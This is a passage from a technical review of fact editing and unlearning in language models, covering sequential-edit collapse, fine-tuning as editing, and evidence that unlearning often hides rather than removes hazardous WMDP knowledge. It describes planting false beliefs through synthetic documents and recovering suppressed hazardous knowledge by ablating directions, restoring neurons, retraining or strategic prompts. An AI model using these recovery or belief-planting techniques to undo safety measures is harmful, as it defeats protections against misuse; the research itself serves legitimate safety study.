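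Liu and colleagues published this analysis in November 2026 to support their method, which adds facts one at a time but gives the same result as adding them in one large batch. In their tests, they made 10,000 edits to each model, one at a time. Methods that didn't account for earlier edits typically broke down after a few hundred, while those that did lasted for thousands. With one version of MEMIT that protected earlier keys, the edited weights suddenly grew much larger at around 6,000 edits, and at the same time the model became much worse at judging whether a text was positive or negative. Trimming each change after calculating it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero, delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits.

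The limits assume that keys and shifts never exceed a fixed size. This assumption fails near collapse, because larger weights can produce larger keys and shifts, which lead to larger edits. The analysis therefore explains the slow drift towards collapse better than the sudden breakdown at the end.

Liu and colleagues' own method held up much better. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, it still had a success rate of 91.3%, and the model scored 70.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. But the method scored only 8.8% for leaving answers to unrelated prompts unchanged. That score was already only 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so either the early edits caused most of the drop or the score was low to begin with. Good results on general tests don't guarantee that an edited model still gets similar facts right.

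### Answers to ordinary questions

Even a single edit looks less successful when researchers test it the way people use a model. Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 general-knowledge questions drawn from three existing collections. They edited the right answers into models that had got them wrong, using a fresh copy of the model for each question. Under the usual editing tests, six methods succeeded about 96% of the time on average. When Llama 2 7B had to answer the questions normally, the average fell to 38.5%.

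Most of the gap came from the scoring. The researchers found four problems with the usual tests:

1. The test prompt is identical to the prompt used for the edit. A real question often comes with instructions or other text around it.
2. While the model writes its answer, the test feeds it the correct previous words, a practice called teacher forcing. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets the first name wrong, the test supplies "Horacio" and the model can still get credit for "Coppola".
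3. The test cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. One edited model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", which was right, but went on to write "ends at noon on April 2nd".
4. A partly correct answer earns partial credit.

Cutting off the model's output made a particularly large difference to the results. In a test on Llama 3 8B with instructions before each question, ROME's success rate was 78.3% when the test cut off the answers and 55.6% when they ran until they ended on their own. Many of the additional failures were repetitions or irrelevant remarks after a correct answer. In those cases the edit put the new fact into the model but also disturbed its ability to finish a sentence, which a user would notice.

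The methods also varied widely around the 38.5% average. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added components instead of the original weights, scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The best result in Llama 2, 61.1%, came from a form of fine-tuning called FT-M. After 1,000 edits in a row, FT-M still averaged 40.5% across three models, far ahead of the other methods. But it had also badly damaged the models, which answered between 0.4% and 20.4% of unrelated questions correctly.

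### Fine-tuning as an editing method

Fine-tuning got its poor reputation from simple versions that trained a model only on the new facts. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) trained GPT-J this way on 10,000 CounterFact statements. The model scored 79.6% for efficacy, 58.5% for generalisation and 36.8% for specificity, all far below MEMIT's scores on the same task.

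They then calculated the loss only on the new answer, ignoring the words leading up to it, and added training examples. For each edit, they added 15 versions of the prompt with random text in front, which helped the model generalise, and 20 facts that should stay the same, which protected other knowledge. The scores rose to 98.8%, 93.6% and 72.0%, about level with MEMIT. When they trained only layers 3 to 5, which are among the layers MEMIT edits, specificity rose to 80.2% and generalisation to 96.8%.

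This version of fine-tuning made the model's text much more repetitive, but adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training mostly fixed that. The fine-tuning also took more than two hours on eight graphics processors.

Much of the remaining weakness came from the order of training. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with the QAEdit test, points out that editing studies usually trained a model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. The paper calls this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning it goes through the whole set of examples many times and makes small changes on each pass.

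With 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B, switching FT-M from depth-first to breadth-first training raised its success rate from 75.3% to 99.7%. The same switch raised the rate for AdaLoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, from 3.8% to 90.5%. When the researchers split the facts into five groups, all five improved together in breadth-first training, while in depth-first training the early groups did well at first and then declined as the model learned the later ones.

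Changing the order helped the model learn the new facts, but its general abilities still suffered. The researchers reduced this damage by calculating each weight change from several facts instead of one, so the quirks of a single example had less influence.

Finally, to find the best place to train, they tried five options in each of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers: the whole layer, the attention part, the MLP part, and each of the MLP's two main matrices. The model could learn the new facts in nearly all of these 160 locations. Training in early layers generalised best to new wordings, while training in later layers did less harm to general abilities. They chose the matrix of value vectors, in layer 22 for Llama 3 and layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B.

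The resulting method is called LocFT-BF. The table shows the results after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. The models wrote their answers without teacher forcing. General ability is the average score on five standard tests.

| Model and method | New fact learned | Correct on rewordings | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | – | – | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 |
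| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unedited | – | – | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 39.6% | 32.1% | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 2.7% | 2.3% | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LocFT-BF | 98.9% | 74.4% | 59.1 |

On CounterFact, models trained with LocFT-BF also learned nearly all the new facts, but they were weaker on reworded prompts. Qwen2.5-7B answered 11.8% of these correctly after LocFT-BF, compared with 40.9% after MEMIT.

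Yang and colleagues then increased the number of edits to 100,000. With LocFT-BF, the model still learned nearly all of the facts and kept its general ability, but it became less reliable on rewordings. With the two strongest competing methods, general ability fell sharply after 20,000 edits. LocFT-BF also worked in the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5-72B. After 1,000 edits, that model gave about 99% of the new answers, and its general ability was down by only about one point. The researchers used either the same layer number as in the 7-billion-weight version or the layer at the same relative depth, and both worked without a new search for the location.

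These results may somewhat overstate how well fine-tuning works. Breadth-first training can revisit every fact many times, which helps only if the facts arrive in batches or the developer keeps the old ones for later training. Yang and colleagues argue that updates rarely arrive one by one in practice, which seems reasonable for a developer who updates a model every month. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that locate-then-edit methods also last much longer when they treat all the facts as one batch.

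More seriously, the study measured general ability but not whether similar facts stayed the same. Someone who used LocFT-BF to change Jordan's sport would still need to check whether Kobe Bryant's had changed too. Shi's results are a reason for concern, although they came from fine-tuning that used depth-first training on single facts and spread the changes over every layer.

### What the training text contributes

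Fine-tuning can also use much richer material than a single sentence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

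The fine-tuned models applied such claims in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They mostly kept to the claims when a second model argued against them over several turns. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were less stable. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, but the task suited it badly because the researchers had to break a story of several paragraphs into one-sentence edits.

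Shi found AlphaEdit better than plain fine-tuning at making a new fact usable, while Slocum and colleagues found the opposite. The difference probably comes from the training text and the type of question. Shi trained on seven short sentences and asked for an immediate answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues trained on documents that explained background and consequences, and the models could reason in writing. A developer who wants a model to know where Anna's new employer has its headquarters could therefore fine-tune it on text that includes the location, but would have to write that text first.

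### Where editing and fine-tuning overlap

Editing and fine-tuning overlap in how they work. ROME uses gradient descent to find the new value for a fact, and the fine-tuning method LocFT-BF trains only one matrix in Llama 3, of the same kind that ROME changes. The main difference is that ROME sets a target inside the model, at the subject's name, while ordinary fine-tuning sets a target only for the final answer. LEGIBLE sets targets in both places.

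The part of the network that LocFT-BF changes was chosen by trying many places and comparing the results, not by tracing where the model stored the facts. Restricting the change to a small part of the network that tolerates it well seems to be enough to make a model state a new fact. Knowing how the model retrieves facts helps more when the model has to reason with the new fact, because the change must then reach the layers that use it.

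## What fine-tuning against an answer leaves in the weights

A developer who wants a model to call Michael Jordan a baseball player can train it on sentences about baseball. If the developer only wants to remove the answer "basketball", there is no new fact to train on, so they have to choose another training objective. Some unlearning methods train the model to make the old answer unlikely, others train it to refuse to answer, and others scramble its internal states. All of them can lower the model's score on a test of the unwanted knowledge, but researchers who have examined the internals of the resulting models have mostly found that much of the knowledge is still there.

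### Making the old answer unlikely

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. As Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, it maximises the loss on the examples in the forget set, where ordinary training would minimise it. This amounts to making the following quantity as small as possible:

average of log *P*(unwanted answer given the question).

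Gradient ascent has no natural end, because the logarithm of the probability *P* has no lower limit. At the model's output, the push on the score of "basketball" is proportional to 1 − *P*. This push fades in ordinary training, which raises *P* towards 1, but strengthens in gradient ascent, which lowers *P*. When *P* falls from 0.90 to 0.01, 1 − *P* grows from 0.10 to 0.99. By then the model has stopped answering "basketball", but the training is still changing its weights and can ruin its other abilities.

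A common remedy, called gradient difference, adds ordinary training on a retain set. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on Llama 3.2 3B. The model's score on facts it was supposed to keep fell from 89% to 58% after gradient ascent and to 81% after gradient difference.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a built-in brake. Let *r* be the probability of the unwanted answer now, divided by its probability before unlearning began. NPO minimises

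loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + *r*ᵝ),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As *r* approaches zero, so does the loss, and there is nothing more to gain. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO pushes each answer down in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by

2*r*ᵝ / (1 + *r*ᵝ).

This factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.2 when the answer's probability drops from 0.90 to 0.10. With β = 0.1, which developers often use, training slows much later, and the factor falls to 0.02 only when the answer has become 10²⁰ times less likely. Such a large drop is possible for a long answer because its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

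Training is more stable with NPO than with gradient ascent, but both reward the model for assigning a low probability to certain words after certain questions.

### Refusals and scrambled states

Refusal training is the simplest approach. The developer pairs every question in the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model to give that reply. The loss doesn't include the old answer, so "basketball" becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both replies and trains the model to favour the refusal over the old answer more strongly than it did before. NPO uses DPO's loss without the preferred reply.

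Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) sets a target inside the model. Li and colleagues published it in 2024 together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes as 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for truly harmful knowledge. The benchmark also supplies texts to forget and texts to retain for biology and cybersecurity. RMU's loss has a term for each:

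loss = average over forget texts of |*h* − *cu*|² + α × average over retain texts of |*h* − *h*₀|².

Here *h* is the running vector after a chosen layer of the model being trained, and *h*₀ is the original model's vector at the same place. The vector *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* is a large number, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The loss is lowest when the model replaces its running vector with a long, meaningless one on text about hacking and keeps the original vector on other text.

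### How the loss can fall while the fact stays

A toy model with invented numbers shows how training on outputs can spare the stored fact. Let *v* be the strength of the stored link between Jordan and basketball, *g* how strongly the later attention heads extract it, and *n* anything else in the network that counts against "basketball". The score for the answer is

*s* = *gv* − *n*.

Suppose *v* = 4, *g* = 1 and *n* = 0, so the score is 4, and the developer wants it down to 0. Gradient descent changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on the score. That effect is 4 for *g* (a change in *g* is multiplied by *v*) but only 1 for *v* and 1 for *n*. A single step, just large enough to bring the score to 0, has these results:

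| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stored link, *v* | 4 | 3.77 |
| Extraction, *g* | 1 | 0.06 |
| Opposing term, *n* | 0 | 0.23 |
| Score, *s* | 4 | 0 |

The model no longer gives the answer, but 94% of the stored link remains. If the strengths were reversed, with a weak link and strong extraction, fine-tuning would mostly change the link. Fine-tuning can therefore remove a fact as well as hide it.

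The retain set may make fine-tuning more likely to hide the fact instead of removing it. The heads that extract Jordan's sport do the same for other athletes, so weakening them would make the model worse at questions about Kobe Bryant. A retain set with such questions would penalise that. An opposing term that is active only when the text mentions Jordan lowers the correct answer's score for him without changing it for Bryant.

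Ordinary refusals can interfere with retrieval too. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added an opening sentence suggesting that the user had harmful plans, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Features that detect harm combined with a refusal feature to reduce certain heads' attention to the correct option. Countering the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. The model had not undergone unlearning, and the same weights answered every question correctly without the added sentence, so missing knowledge cannot explain the low score.

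Most unlearned models don't seem to be refusing in this way, however. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a refusal direction in models trained to forget WMDP's biology material by six methods, including RMU, NPO and a method based on "I don't know" answers. Only one model, made with a variant of RMU, had a clean refusal direction, and removing it cut that model's refusals from 98% to 0%. If the other models also retain the knowledge, it must be suppressed in some other way.

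### What RMU does to the residual stream

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) compares the open model Zephyr 7B with a version that RMU had trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. On hazardous questions, the two models' running vectors were similar until layer 8, where the RMU model's vectors became much longer and pointed in a different direction. RMU's loss had trained the vector at that layer to change in this way. The later layers couldn't produce a sensible answer from the changed vector, and the model replied with line breaks and repetitions of "The".

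For each subject, the researchers estimated the direction of this junk by averaging the difference between the two models. They then stopped the RMU model from writing anything in those directions, and it became coherent again. On WMDP, it regained about 71% of the points it had lost in biology and about 45% of those it had lost in cybersecurity. Some of its new answers were wrong. For example, when asked about a virus mutation that the original model could name, it answered that no such mutation was known.

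The points that did not come back may reflect real removal. RMU's code changes only the value vectors of MLP neurons, not their keys. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that neurons active on hazardous text now add junk instead of their old contribution, which is lost. Their early attempts to confirm this were inconclusive. The missing points could also be due to leftover junk that kept disturbing the model, since the estimated directions are only approximate. The study took a few days and covered one pair of models, but it shows that using an internal target does not guarantee removal. RMU's target is a vector that passes through the model, and most of the weights that hold the facts can stay unchanged.

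### Models that were trained to forget hacking

In a larger study published in November 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap took publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP and compared them neuron by neuron with the original model. They conclude that most of the training methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

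凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the figures. In the usual test, a model reads each of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions with four answers labelled A to D and picks a letter. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the wording of the answers. Of the 23 unlearned models, 14 still gave the right answer the highest probability for most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

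A model can easily fail the letter test for reasons unrelated to hacking. It has to read four options, match one to the facts it has stored and output the corresponding letter, and training can break any of these steps. A model that always answers "A" would score about 25% whatever facts it has stored. Scoring the wording of the answers avoids this problem, but a model never trained on text about hacking can still pick a right answer because it sounds more plausible than the wrong ones. A retrained reference model would show how many questions can be answered this way. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or their training may have disrupted them so badly that they failed both tests.

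The neuron comparison revealed two ways of hiding an answer. In some models, text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that spoils the rest of the calculation, much like RMU's junk. Shone and Dunlap liken this to a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful in the letter test worked this way. That makes sense, because a model whose calculation is spoiled does badly on every question about the topic, including those the training texts didn't cover.

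In models trained with gradient ascent or NPO, the right answer seemed to form about halfway through the layers and then be outweighed near the output. The same was true of SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, and of TAR, a method designed to withstand later retraining. Training had multiplied the activations of a group of neurons that are active on all kinds of text by 3 to 50, and with TAR by up to several hundred. In the toy model, this would be a large increase in *n* with little change in *v*.

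Shone and Dunlap also tested whether undoing these changes would bring the answers back. In models unlearned with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, the internal states shifted in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must still have been in the weights.

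In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers come first again. This evidence is a little weaker, because the restored neurons could have brought back some knowledge. They can hardly have brought back much, since in the companion post on how models store facts, Shone and Dunlap had to disable between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a single fact in 15 of the 18 cases they tried.

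### Neurons that work against the answer

*Erase or Hide?* looks for the same effect in facts about celebrities, such as which country Donald Trump comes from. Yang and colleagues gave every neuron a score for its influence on the right answer:

influence = activation × rate at which *P*(right answer) changes with the activation.

This score is similar to the one Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, but it takes less computation because it is calculated at one point instead of averaged over 20 steps. It is positive for neurons that support the answer and negative for those that oppose it. If unlearning removed a fact, the positive scores should shrink. For most of the methods tested, the negative scores grew in magnitude by considerably more than the positive ones shrank. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons", and argue that the fact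 can return if later training disturbs them.

The scores may exaggerate this pattern. A neuron's effect on the answer's probability, *P*, depends on *P*(1 − *P*), which is about 0.05 when *P* is 0.95 and 0.22 when *P* is 0.33. An unchanged neuron could therefore score more than four times as high after unlearning, because *P* is lower. Opposing neurons would then seem to have grown stronger, and supporting neurons would not seem to have weakened, even if training had created no new opposition.

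The second part of the study doesn't depend on these scores. Yang and colleagues designed a method called SSIUU, which adds a penalty to gradient difference. At each training step, the penalty compares the scores of the opposing neurons with their scores one step earlier and grows with the difference. The model can then lower the unwanted answer's probability only by weakening the neurons that support it. The researchers retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and asked it about the others, or retrained it on 1,000 ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with the facts. Before retraining, accuracy on the forgotten facts was 0% in every case. The results for Llama 3.2 3B were:

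| Unlearning method | Score on facts to keep | Forgotten facts recovered after retraining on a tenth of them | Recovered after retraining on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.4% | 68.4% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% | 48.1% | 33.3% |
| DPO | 81.5% | 31.6% | 15.3% |
| NPO | 77.6% | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| RMU | 77.8% | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| SSIUU | 84.7% | 14.8% | 13.3% |

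The questions had three options each, so guessing would get about a third right. Most of the figures in the last column are below that level, so they are poor evidence that any knowledge returned. The 68% after gradient ascent and the 53% after RMU are much harder to explain by guessing.

SSIUU's advantage over gradient difference supports the idea that opposing neurons make unlearning fragile, because its penalty is the only major difference between the two methods. SSIUU did less well on Qwen 2.5 3B when the researchers retrained on 30% of the forgotten facts instead of 10%, and 29% of the remaining facts came back. On Llama, NPO resisted retraining almost as well as SSIUU, even though Shone and Dunlap found that it mostly blocks answers near the output. Perhaps some blocks survive a short retraining, in which case a low recovery rate isn't proof of removal either.

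### Networks small enough to read

With language models, researchers have to infer from scores and interventions whether a fact is still stored. Kodama and colleagues avoided this by using two-layer networks whose weights a person can read directly. They trained each network to respond if at least one of a set of logical rules is met, with each rule standing in for a fact. One rule might be that inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 must all be on. After training, some neurons have clearly positive weights on the inputs of a particular rule, while others suppress false alarms.

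The researchers then erased one rule until the network never recognised it, while trying to keep the others working. They compared gradient ascent with two other methods. The task vector method trains a copy of the network to be better at the unwanted rule, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only examples that don't involve the unwanted rule.

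They measured the cosine distance between the rule's weights before and after each method. This distance is 0 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For the neurons that recognise rules, it was 0.000 after gradient ascent, 0.004 after the task vector method and 1.013 after distillation. After the first two methods, the network had stopped responding to the rule, although its pattern in the weights was almost unchanged. The weights could still have shrunk, because cosine distance ignores length.

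Further training confirmed the difference. Kodama and colleagues counted how many passes through the data, up to 60, each network needed before it recognised the erased rule 80% of the time:

| Erasure method | Trained on the erased rule only | Trained on all rules | Trained on the other rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never got there) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never got there) |
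| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

Most surprisingly, nearly half of the networks that had undergone gradient ascent, and most of those treated with the task vector method, recovered the erased rule without seeing any examples of it (last column).

Training on the other rules seems to pull the network back to the arrangement of weights that had served all its rules before, which also restores the erased rule. The researchers split each change in the weights during recovery into a part along the line of the original erasure and a part at right angles to it. On average, between 91% and 100% of the change lay along that line. Random drift would go in all directions, so this result makes it less likely that the rule returns simply because any small disturbance can undo a shallow erasure.

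Distillation did well because the new network never learned the rule, so it is close to a retrained reference model. Distilling a large language model would take far more compute than gradient ascent. The networks in this experiment are tiny, and nobody knows whether language models recover facts in the same way. But the experiment does rule out one objection to the work on larger models, which is that the knowledge only appears to survive because the tools for finding it are unreliable.

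### When hiding the answer may be enough

A company that keeps its model on its own servers could argue that none of this affects its users, who see only the model's text and can't reset its neurons or remove a direction from its internal states. The company can log their questions, block accounts that behave suspiciously and retrain the model when somebody finds a wording that gets through. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies as already relying on refusals, classifiers and restrictions on who can use which model. Suppression in a monitored service may be enough for a request that only has to meet the output standard, such as stopping a false statement about a private person.

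The argument is weaker for hazardous knowledge, because some users will put effort into their questions, and clever prompts can defeat unlearning as well as refusals and classifiers. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a controlled study in which models appeared to have forgotten certain information on standard tests, but not when given changed questions and strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the information was recovered in up to 84.3% of tests. Monitoring might catch many such attempts, but a company that counts on this is relying more on monitoring than on unlearning.

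Yang and colleagues note that companies such as OpenAI also let customers fine-tune models for their own purposes, so customers can change the weights without seeing them. Some of these customers could undo the unlearning by accident. When Yang and colleagues retrained Qwen 2.5 3B on ordinary instructions after gradient ascent, it got 64% of the forgotten facts right again, nearly twice what guessing would achieve. Screening the training data for hazardous material would not have prevented this, because the data contained none.

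## Removing knowledge from the place where it is held

Fine-tuning a model against an answer can leave the fact in its weights, because the loss also falls when another part of the network outweighs the fact. A developer could try to prevent this by letting training change only the weights that hold the fact. In the toy model, where the score for "basketball" is *gv* − *n*, if training can change only the stored link *v*, the score reaches 0 only when *v* does.

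Experiments support this idea only in part. Removing facts by fine-tuning only the layers that look them up has withstood new question formats and retraining better than fine-tuning the parts that causal tracing picks out. Its advantage over training the whole model is smaller and less consistent. Two groups have also planted facts in weights they chose, so they knew where the facts were. Updating those weights made no measurable difference in one study and seemed to help in the other, though not with every type of data.

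### Setting value vectors to zero

The most direct way to remove a fact is to delete the value vectors that supply it. Dai and colleagues tried this on BERT with four types of personal information: birthplace, citizenship, occupation and place of work. For each type, they identified the knowledge neurons of all the facts in their data and set the value vectors of the 20 most frequent neurons to zero. These neurons could still activate but no longer added anything to the residual stream.

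The researchers measured the effect as perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the right answers. For places of work, perplexity rose from 58 to 140, so the probability of a typical right answer fell from 1.7% to 0.7%. Perplexity slightly more than doubled for birthplaces and occupations, but rose by 37% for citizenship and by only 1% to 10% for other types of fact.

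This falls well short of removal. BERT still gave the right citizenship a typical probability of 2.6%, down from 3.6%, and it had given the right birthplaces very little probability even before the erasure. The method also weakens a type of fact for everyone, whereas someone who asks for erasure wants only their own details removed. Dai and colleagues didn't compare the erasure with deleting random neurons, or retrain the model afterwards. They did use random neurons as a control when they replaced single facts, and the location clearly mattered. Changing about four knowledge neurons altered BERT's answer 48.5% of the time, compared with 4.7% for random neurons.

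In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) used vocabulary projection to find value vectors in two open models that each stand for a single concept. They built a benchmark from hundreds of these "concept vectors". Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Prompts designed to get around the unlearning made the vectors more active again. When Hong and colleagues damaged the vectors directly, the models lost the associated knowledge and became harder to trick.

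This is good evidence that the stored vectors matter, at least for the concepts in the benchmark. But the benchmark includes only concepts that have a vector people can interpret, and many facts depend on dozens of neurons instead. A developer also has to find the right vector. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that Hong and colleagues found no unlearning method that could remove the remaining knowledge without being given its location.

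### Training only the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning but restricted it to chosen parts of a model. They tested this on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using facts from CounterFact and the sports played by 1,567 athletes.

In one version, training could change only the MLP layers that write a subject's attributes into the residual stream. To find these layers for athletes, the researchers trained a probe at every layer and chose those where its accuracy rose steeply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. Such a probe needs a small set of possible answers, which CounterFact doesn't have, so there they used path patching twice. They first looked for the parts that extract the fact, which are the heads and MLP layers that directly affect the answer's score, and then for MLP layers that affect the score through those parts.

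In other versions, training could change only the parts with the largest effect on the final answer. The researchers found these parts by causal tracing or by attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients. For comparison, they trained the whole model, all the MLP layers, and random parts with the same number of weights as the selected ones.

The researchers trained models to assign a new sport to 16 or 64 athletes, and all the models did about equally well on the prompt used in training. On multiple-choice questions with four sports, models that had learned the change in their lookup layers chose the new sport more often than the other models did, by a margin of more than 40%. On CounterFact, training the lookup layers also gave the best results on multiple-choice questions and rewordings, and did slightly less damage to similar facts. The advantage nearly disappeared when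 the researchers changed the sport of every player of one sport to golf.

In another test they made the models forget that basketball players play basketball, without supplying a new sport. The loss was −log(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of "basketball". At the output, its push on the score of "basketball" is proportional to *P*, so it fades as the answer disappears, whereas the push of gradient ascent gets stronger. The results were:

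| Part of the model trained | "Basketball" on the usual prompt | "Basketball" in multiple choice | Other athletes' sports correct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Parts found by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Parts found by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
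| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

After training guided by attribution patching, the model never gave the old answer on the usual prompt but still chose it for 77% of the multiple-choice questions. The choice of location matters here. The gap between training the lookup layers and training the whole model is harder to interpret. A model that had lost the fact and guessed among four sports would pick basketball 25% of the time. Both models pick it less often, so they seem to have learned to avoid basketball rather than lost the fact, and 11% isn't necessarily closer to removal than 20%.

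Retraining is a better test of whether knowledge has been removed. Guo and colleagues edited models to change some athletes' sports, retrained them on the true sports of half of those athletes, and asked about the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the true sports after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. However, edits to the whole model, all the MLP layers or even random parts were competitive with edits to the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7% of the facts, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

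Probes gave similar results. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe could still recover nearly every athlete's original sport from the early layers. It recovered the original sport least often after edits to the lookup layers, although in Gemma 2 9B, training the whole model worked about as well as editing those layers.

To see where each version acts, the researchers let training choose about 6 million weights to set to zero, this time to change CounterFact facts. When it could choose from the whole model, it zeroed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads but only 0.10% of those in the lookup layers. In the toy model, too, gradient descent mostly weakened the extraction and left the stored link nearly intact. The explanation works less well for causal tracing, because the shares there were nearly the same, at 0.11% for extraction heads, 0.15% for extraction MLP layers and 0.13%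 for lookup layers.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to remove a fact, much as Hase and colleagues found for editing. Its evidence that training only the lookup layers works better than training the whole model is weaker and comes mainly from the multiple-choice results for edited facts.

### Planting facts in chosen value vectors

Guo and colleagues had to infer where their models look facts up. If a localised method fails in such a study, the researchers may have picked the wrong place. Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested three existing localisation methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They used each method to rank a model's value vectors, then applied NPO to the top 10% to make the model forget a tenth of the answers. In both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, applying NPO to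 a random 10% of value vectors balanced forgetting and retention slightly better than using any of the three methods.

They then removed the uncertainty about location:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set only, which gave them a reference model that had never seen the forget set.
2. They picked a random 10% of this model's value vectors and trained only those on the forget set, so everything the model learned from it had to be in those vectors.
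3. They tried to undo this training by changing either the same value vectors or a different random 10%.

The main score was based on extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete without help. A model that needs the first three words of a ten-word answer to get the rest right has an extraction strength of about 0.7. The researchers tracked this for the forget set and the retain set throughout unlearning and combined the two curves into one number, which is higher when a model forgets a lot of the first set and retains a lot of the second. They also measured forgetting when a model's general usefulness had dropped to 95% of its original level.

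Knowing the location made no clear difference. With NPO in Llama 3.1 8B, the combined score was 0.619 for the right value vectors and 0.625 for random ones. Testing four unlearning methods (including RMU) on two models with two scores gave 16 comparisons. The right vectors did better in nine and the random ones in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3. Five runs per setting are too few to detect a small benefit, but the average combined scores never differed by more than 0.007.

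Lee and colleagues thought the losses might be to blame, since most of them depend only on the model's answer. So they trained the model to reproduce the reference model's MLP outputs at every layer. Changing the randomly chosen value vectors brought the outputs about as close to the reference as changing the right ones.

An example with two neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose neuron A holds a planted fact and neuron B does not, and a question activates A at 2 and B at 1. A then adds 2*v*ᴀ to the layer's output. Training can get rid of this contribution by setting *v*ᴀ to zero or by subtracting 2*v*ᴀ from B's value vector, and for this question the output is the same either way. But suppose another wording activates A at 2 and B at only 0.5. If training changed B, what remains of A's contribution is

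2*v*ᴀ − 0.5 × 2*v*ᴀ = *v*ᴀ,

which is half of what A added before. If training set *v*ᴀ to zero, nothing remains.

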